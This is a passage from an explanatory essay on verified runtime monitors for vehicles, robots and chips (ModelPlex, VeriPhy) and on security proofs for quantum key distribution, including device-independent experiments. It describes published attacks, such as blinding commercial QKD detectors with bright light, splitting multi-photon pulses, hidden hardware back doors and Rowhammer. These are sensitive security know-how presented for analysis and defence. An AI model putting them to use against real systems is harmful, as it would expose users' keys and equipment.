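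ModelPlex replaces the broad assumption that the vehicle will always move as the model describes with narrower ones about sensors, short intervals and the fallback. Engineers can test most of these in a workshop. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* claims that the safety guarantees can "transcend models and translate into reality", which is too strong if it means that they no longer depend on assumptions about the physical device.

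### From the monitor to machine code

A programmer might still make a mistake when implementing a test that is correct on paper. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built tools that generate the program automatically and prove that it preserves the safety result. Their example is a slow robot that must not hit obstacles in a corridor. They assume that the robot can stop instantly, which they consider accurate enough because its brakes are strong for its speed. The robot may drive only if it could not reach the obstacle before the next decision, even at top speed.

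VeriPhy, by Bohrer and colleagues, wraps an untrusted controller in a verified program that replaces any unsafe command with an order to stop. The proof about motion uses real numbers, but the program uses 32-bit whole numbers, so it calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the true value. If a rule requires a distance of at least 100 centimetres and rounding leaves the result between 99 and 101, the program treats the answer as "unknown" and stops the robot. The verified CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code.

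This work used three proof assistants. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page by one of VeriPhy's developers, explains that KeYmaera X proves the model safe and Isabelle handles the intervals. HOL supports the compiler. Bohrer and colleagues also wrote a verified program that rechecks the KeYmaera X proofs, so a bug in KeYmaera X alone wouldn't invalidate the result. They still had to trust the software that solves problems in real arithmetic, a small program that reads in the proofs, and the separation of the untrusted controller's memory from the monitor's, which Rowhammer attacks can break.

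The final theorem also assumes that the sensor readings are exact, although the intervals could in principle represent sensor errors. If the readings don't fit the model of the robot's motion, the verified program reports a violation and hands control to best-effort software that has no guarantee. Later work by the same group uses a form of hybrid games to make the method more robust and extend it to more kinds of model.

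### Whether a chip could be monitored

A chip is much harder to monitor than a vehicle. ModelPlex normally needs a measured value for every variable that changes in the model. Two numbers describe the vehicle's state, and sensors measure both. A circuit model of a processor has a voltage for each of its billions of wires, and nobody can attach a sensor to every wire. Additional sensors would also be circuits on the same chip, with voltages of their own.

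A monitor could instead check whether some set of unmeasured voltages would explain the few quantities it can measure. But a chip with a hidden capacitor, like the one Tegmark and Omohundro describe, could pass every such check until its back door opened.

Chips can monitor some premises about their environment, such as the supply voltage that proofs about gates assume. Gaps between readings are a bigger problem than for a vehicle, though. A sensor that measures the voltage a million times a second takes one reading per thousand ticks of a 1 GHz clock, so an attacker could disturb the supply for a few ticks undetected. An analogue circuit that responds continuously would be faster but would still measure the voltage only where it was connected.

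Monitoring what the chip controls is more practical. In the DNA synthesiser, the second signature-checking chip could also monitor the commands to the valves. A valve that takes 10 milliseconds to open gives this chip 10 million clock ticks to reject a command. The fallback is also more reliable than a vehicle's brakes, because springs can hold the valves shut whenever the power is off. This wouldn't help with a chip that must keep a secret, because no fallback can undo the leak of a cryptographic key through radio emissions.

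## Quantum cryptography, where security proofs start from physical law

Quantum cryptographers have gone further than anyone else in using laws of physics as premises of security proofs. Their main application is quantum key distribution (QKD), in which two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, produce a shared secret key, a string of random bits they can later use to encrypt messages. The proofs assume that an eavesdropper, Eve, can control the line between them and use any computer or other equipment that quantum theory allows. By contrast, ordinary key exchange is secure only if some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is too hard for her to solve.

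### Sharing a key with single photons

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed the first QKD protocol, known as BB84, in 1984. In a common version, Alice encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, the direction in which its electric field vibrates, using either of two codes called bases. In the upright basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two diagonals mean 0 and 1. Measuring a photon in the basis Alice used gives her bit. Measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and leaves the photon with the polarisation just measured, which erases Alice's bit.

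The protocol has five steps:

1. Alice chooses random bits and a random basis for each, and sends the photons.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis he chooses at random.
3. They announce their bases publicly and discard the bits for which they chose differently, about half of the total.
4. They publicly compare a random sample of the remaining bits. If the share that disagrees, Q, is too high, they give up.
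5. Alice sends Bob enough information to correct his other errors, and both then shorten the key by a public recipe that removes whatever Eve may have learned.

Suppose Eve measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong basis half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the compared bits disagree. If she measures only 12 per cent of the photons, Q is 3 per cent.

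A cleverer Eve might let each photon interact gently with a probe and measure the probe later. Quantum theory limits this too. Any two states have an overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. A horizontal photon and a diagonal one have an overlap of 1/√2. As long as nobody measures a system, its evolution leaves the overlap between its possible states unchanged. Suppose the photon leaves Eve's equipment undisturbed in both cases, and let e be the overlap between the two states in which her probe may end up. The probe always starts in the same state, so

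(1/√2) × 1 = (1/√2) × e

and e = 1. The probe ends up in the same state either way, and Eve has learned nothing. To learn anything that distinguishes the two states, she has to disturb at least one of them. The argument doesn't mention how the probe works, so it covers probes that nobody has invented.

### The Shor–Preskill proof

A full proof has to cover an Eve who stores all her probes and measures them together after hearing Alice and Bob's public discussion. According to Renato Renner's thesis, *Security of Quantum Key Distribution*, Dominic Mayers proved BB84 secure against arbitrary attacks in 1996, more than a decade after the protocol was proposed. In 2000, Shor and Preskill's *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol* gave a much simpler proof by comparing BB84 with a protocol that is easier to analyse.

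In that protocol, Alice creates entangled pairs of particles and sends Bob one particle from each pair. Describing each particle separately cannot fully describe the joint state of an entangled pair. If Alice and Bob measure a perfectly entangled pair in the same basis, they get the same random bit, and nothing else is correlated with it. Alice and Bob test a random sample of the pairs. If they find few enough errors, they can distil the rest into a smaller number of almost perfect pairs, whose bits Eve cannot know.

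Distilling pairs requires a quantum computer, so Shor and Preskill removed that step. Alice can measure her particles before or after she sends Bob his, with no difference to Bob or Eve. If she measures first, she is sending random bits in random bases. Distillation corrects two types of error, but Bob needs only the corrections that affect his bit values. The resulting protocol is BB84, and its security follows from that of the first protocol.

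For a long key, the secret fraction of the corrected bits is

r = 1 − 2h(Q)

where h is the binary entropy,

h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q)

The formula r = 1 − 2h(Q) subtracts h(Q) once for the correction information, which Eve overhears, and once for what she could have learned while causing an error rate of Q. At Q = 3 per cent, h is about 0.194 and r about 0.61, so 1,000 bits yield about 610 secret ones. The key rate r reaches zero when Q is near 11 per cent.

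Eve might be lucky, with few errors in the sample and many in the rest. She can't arrange this, because she doesn't know which bits Alice and Bob will compare. If they compare n bits and keep another n, the probability that more than a fraction δ of the kept bits have errors, while fewer than δ − ε of the compared ones do, is for large n below

exp[−ε²n / 4(δ − δ²)]

With n = 100,000, δ = 5 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, this is about 10⁻²³.

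Quantum theory is the law premise, but the proof also needs premises about the devices. Alice's source must emit one photon at a time, in exactly the intended state. Bob's detectors must respond as modelled. Neither laboratory may leak the bits or the choice of basis. Shor and Preskill themselves called the premise about the source a weakness, because most experiments used faint laser pulses, which sometimes contain two photons. If pulses contain 0.1 photons on average, about 5 per cent of the non-empty pulses contain more than one. Eve could keep one photon, let the other through, and measure hers once Alice announces the basis. Later protocols and proofs had Alice vary the brightness of her pulses, which would expose such an attack.

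The proofs also rely on premises about the environment. Eve must not know Alice and Bob's random choices, and Alice and Bob must be able to check that a public message came from the other person. To check this, they need to share a short secret before they start, so QKD mainly expands a key they already have.

### Detectors outside the model

The premise about detectors turned out to be false for products on sale. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, tested systems from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. The proofs modelled Bob's detectors as devices that respond to single photons. Under suitably bright light, the detectors instead behaved like ordinary light meters, and Eve could control what they registered. In the proposed attack, she measures Alice's photons and makes Bob's detectors repeat her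 results whenever he has chosen the same basis as she did. Otherwise they register nothing, which looks like the normal loss of photons on the line. Eve gets the whole key without raising the error rate.

No law of physics failed, since Eve's measurements disturbed Alice's photons as quantum theory requires. But Bob was no longer measuring photons in a way that could reveal the disturbance. Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated control of the detectors but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for these systems. They report that one already existed for a 290-metre experimental system, and they expected most QKD systems with the same type of detector to be vulnerable.

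Lydersen and colleagues told both companies before publishing, and ID Quantique added countermeasures. A meter at Bob's entrance could watch for bright light, but they warned that the proof would then have to include the meter, and that very faint control pulses might escape it. They didn't know how to design a detector that nobody could hack. They still considered such attacks a sign that the field was maturing, since researchers can remove large loopholes and include the remaining imperfections in the proofs. As with Rowhammer defences, this cycle of attack and repair leaves users exposed to the next imperfection.

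### A test that doesn't trust the devices

Device-independent cryptography is meant to end the cycle by dropping the premises about how the quantum devices work. Alice and Bob treat each device as a sealed box that takes an input and gives an output, and they infer secrecy from the statistics of those inputs and outputs.

The usual test is named CHSH after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. In each round, Alice's box receives a random input x and Bob's a random input y, each 0 or 1. Each box answers +1 or −1. Let E(x, y) be the average product of the two answers for a given pair of inputs. The score is

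S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Suppose the boxes contain prepared answers, a₀ and a₁ for Alice's two inputs and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. The four products then combine to

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2 and its average cannot exceed 2. This limit is a Bell inequality, named after the physicist John Bell. Boxes that measure entangled particles can exceed it. With the best settings, each of the four terms contributes 1/√2, which gives S = 2√2, or about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that S cannot be higher than this in quantum theory.

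If Eve knew in advance how both boxes would answer every possible input, they would in effect have prepared answers, and S could not exceed 2. A score above 2 therefore limits her knowledge. Her chance of guessing one of Alice's answers is at most

½ + ½√(2 − S²/4)

The upper bound on Eve's chance of guessing a measurement outcome is 100 per cent at S = 2, about 78 per cent at 2.6, and 50 per cent at 2√2, where she can do no better than a coin toss. The bound holds even if Eve designed the boxes, provided they don't communicate with her or each other when they shouldn't.

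In 2007 Antonio Acín and colleagues used such reasoning to derive a key rate for a standard device-independent protocol:

r = 1 − h(Q) − h(½ + ½√(S²/4 − 1))

The error-correction term is the same as in BB84, but the other term now depends on the measured score. With simple random noise that makes 3 per cent of the key bits wrong, S is about 2.66 and the rate is 0.47, compared with 0.61 for BB84. The rate is lower because the devices are untrusted. The derivation assumed that Eve attacks every round in the same way. A later result, the entropy accumulation theorem, removed that restriction, so the boxes' behaviour may depend on earlier rounds.

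The boxes must answer every time. Suppose both contain the same secret guess at Bob's next input. Bob's box answers +1 if the guess is right and gives no answer if it is wrong. Alice's box answers −1 if the guess and her input are both 1, and +1 otherwise. If Alice and Bob discard the rounds with no answer, they will calculate S = 4, even though the boxes have no quantum parts. They must therefore count a missing answer as some fixed answer, which means lost photons greatly reduce S. An attacker who took over the detectors with bright light would then push S down to 2 or below, and Alice and Bob would stop.

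### From 2 metres to 100 kilometres

Two groups published demonstrations in *Nature* in 2022. Both entangled single atoms and started a round only after a signal confirmed that the entanglement had succeeded, which avoided the problem of missing answers. Lost photons therefore slow the experiment but do not lower S.

Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, used two strontium ions about 2 metres apart. In a trial run they measured S = 2.677 and an error rate of 1.44 per cent. From 1.5 million entangled pairs, created in about eight hours, they obtained 95,884 secret bits and used up 256 bits of an earlier key. Their proof allows a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ that the key isn't secure.

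*Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users* (Zhang, van Leent and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that entangled two rubidium atoms in laboratories 400 metres apart in Munich. The team measured S = 2.578 and an error rate of 7.8 per cent, which would give 0.07 secret bits per round if the number of rounds were unlimited. But they recorded only 3,342 rounds in 75 hours, too few for a key. They calculated that producing one would take at least 175,000 rounds, or more than five months at that rate.

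Distances then grew quickly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, joined two rubidium atoms by 11 kilometres of fibre and collected 1.2 million entangled pairs in 26 days. They estimated that each pair could yield 0.112 secret bits, for a total of about 135,000 bits, or one every 17 seconds. At 100 kilometres, their data still implied a positive key rate for an endless run. The fibre was wound on spools, and all the equipment was in one laboratory. *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) reports S = 2.75, with an uncertainty of about ±0.15. This is above the 2.362 its protocol needs for a positive key rate, again for an endless run.

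*Certification of quantum correlations at arbitrary distances through routed Bell tests* (Sekatski, Pauwels and colleagues, 2026) still describes transmission loss as a major obstacle. In a routed Bell test, a switch sometimes sends a particle to a nearby measuring device instead of the distant one. Few particles are lost on the way to the nearby device, and its results help to certify the equipment.

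The same reasoning can certify random numbers, because an answer that nobody could have predicted is random. In 2010 Stefano Pironio and colleagues obtained 42 certified random bits from two ions a metre apart. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public source of random numbers certified by a Bell test on photons. It succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days. Another experiment that year, by JPMorgan Chase, Quantinuum and others, certified more than 70,000 random bits from a remote quantum computer without a Bell test. Its guarantee depends heavily on a mathematical conjecture, the belief that no conventional supercomputer could have calculated the answers in time.

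### What Alice and Bob still have to trust

Zhang and colleagues write that the name "device-independent" has misled people. A dishonest supplier could hide a small transmitter in one of the boxes to broadcast the key after the protocol ends. The Bell test would not detect it, because the particles would behave perfectly.

Nadlinger and colleagues likewise stress that isolation is an assumption that no device-independent method can check. They point out that no law of physics forbids information from flowing out of a laboratory. The speed of light limits how fast information travels, which can keep Bob's input from reaching Alice's box before the box gives its output. But this limit can't protect a key for as long as it must stay secret, because light can cover the straight-line distance between any two places on Earth in about 40 milliseconds or less.

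In practice, engineering provided the isolation. Each ion had to send a photon into the fibre to become entangled, then be cut off from the fibre before it was measured. Nadlinger and colleagues moved the ion 3 micrometres out of the focus of a lens, which reduced the light reaching the fibre by a factor of more than 10,000. They calculated that the photons that still escaped leaked at most 0.025 bits per round, less than the 0.064 secret bits they gained. They took no special measures against leaks through the laser beams. Zhang and colleagues used a shutter and a filter for isolation.

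The inputs also have to be independent of the boxes. Boxes that had all the inputs beforehand could be programmed with answers that give any score up to 4. Nadlinger and colleagues used a commercial random-number generator and checked its output with standard statistical tests. The generator that Becker and colleagues sabotaged by changing only its dopants also passed such tests.

Finally, Alice and Bob need trusted computers to store their results, calculate S, correct the errors and shorten the key. In the ion experiment these were ordinary PCs and FPGAs. An accidental miscalculation would usually only waste the run, because Alice and Bob compare short fingerprints of their results before they accept the key. A deliberately altered processor is more dangerous because it could report a made-up score or send the key to Eve. Device-independent cryptography removes the premises about photon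 sources and detectors but keeps those about conventional chips.

### The security agencies' objections

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends against using QKD to protect national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc đạt khả năng truyền thông lượng tử*, a Vietnamese news report, lists infrastructure, high cost and poor scaling among the agency's reasons. The NSA also notes that QKD doesn't verify the other party's identity and that an eavesdropper can easily block it. The objection most relevant to security proofs is that a real system's security comes from its hardware and engineering, and is more limited than what the laws of physics guarantee in theory.

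Security agencies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden took a similar view in 2024, writing that QKD was suitable only for niche uses. Like the NSA, they prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that people believe even quantum computers cannot solve. Governments are building QKD networks anyway. Tech Times' *Quantum Key Distribution Spans 303 km Over Live Swedish Fiber* (2026) describes a conventional, device-dependent link meant as a model for a European network.

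In 2023, Renner and Ramona Wolf argued that some of the NSA's objections were unjustified and that research could be expected to resolve others. Supporters also point out that Eve has to attack QKD while Alice and Bob are making the key. With a post-quantum method, she can record their messages today and read them in 30 years if someone has solved the underlying mathematical problem by then. This gives QKD an advantage for messages that must stay secret for a long time.

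The device-independent results strengthen the reply about hardware. ERR Novaator's *Kvantfüüsikud astusid suure sammu häkkimiskindla interneti suunas*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, quotes Renner calling the 11-kilometre experiment a huge technological achievement. It also reports that Tracy Northup, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, thinks the approach ends the game of cat and mouse and makes hacking impossible in principle. That claim is fair for attacks on the detectors, but not for attacks on the random-number generator, the computers or the laboratory walls.

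The agencies have the better case for now. According to VietTimes, Steve Rolston, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told reporters that the key rate was very low and that real telecommunications fibre is exposed to vibrations and temperature changes that spooled laboratory fibre is not. Longer networks currently pass keys through relay stations, such as those about 100 kilometres apart between Beijing and Shanghai, and users have to trust every station. A bank that adopts post-quantum cryptography has to trust a conjecture and its computers. Today's QKD creates keys without relying on the conjecture, but the bank still has to trust its computers, along with several new premises about optical equipment.

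### Whether other devices could be tested this way

Device-independent proofs reach a conclusion about physical boxes without describing their insides, which no proof about a processor has done. This is possible because secrecy here is a statistical property, which Alice and Bob can estimate from the boxes' outputs. Quantum theory limits what Eve can know at a given score, whatever mechanism produced it.

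The boxes are also easy to test because each accepts only a few different inputs, at most four in these experiments. In the ion experiment, the bits of the key come from an input to Alice's box that the Bell test also uses. Her box receives the same input in both cases, so it can't behave well only when it is being tested. An altered signature-checking chip, by contrast, can give the right output for every number except one. No law of physics connects its output for that number with its other outputs, so no score calculated from its tests could rule out a back door.

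The method transfers to some other quantum devices. In 2013 Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed that someone with only a conventional computer can use Bell tests to check that two untrusted quantum computers have carried out a given calculation. The quantum computers must not communicate with each other, and the conventional computer must work correctly.

Location is one of the few properties of conventional devices that a physical law bounds so directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested hardware that stops working outside a set area. Suppose an inspector sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, whatever signed it is at most 150 kilometres away. The inspector needs a reliable clock but no model of the chip's transistors. However, the test locates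 the key, so it locates the chip only if nobody has copied the key out of it.
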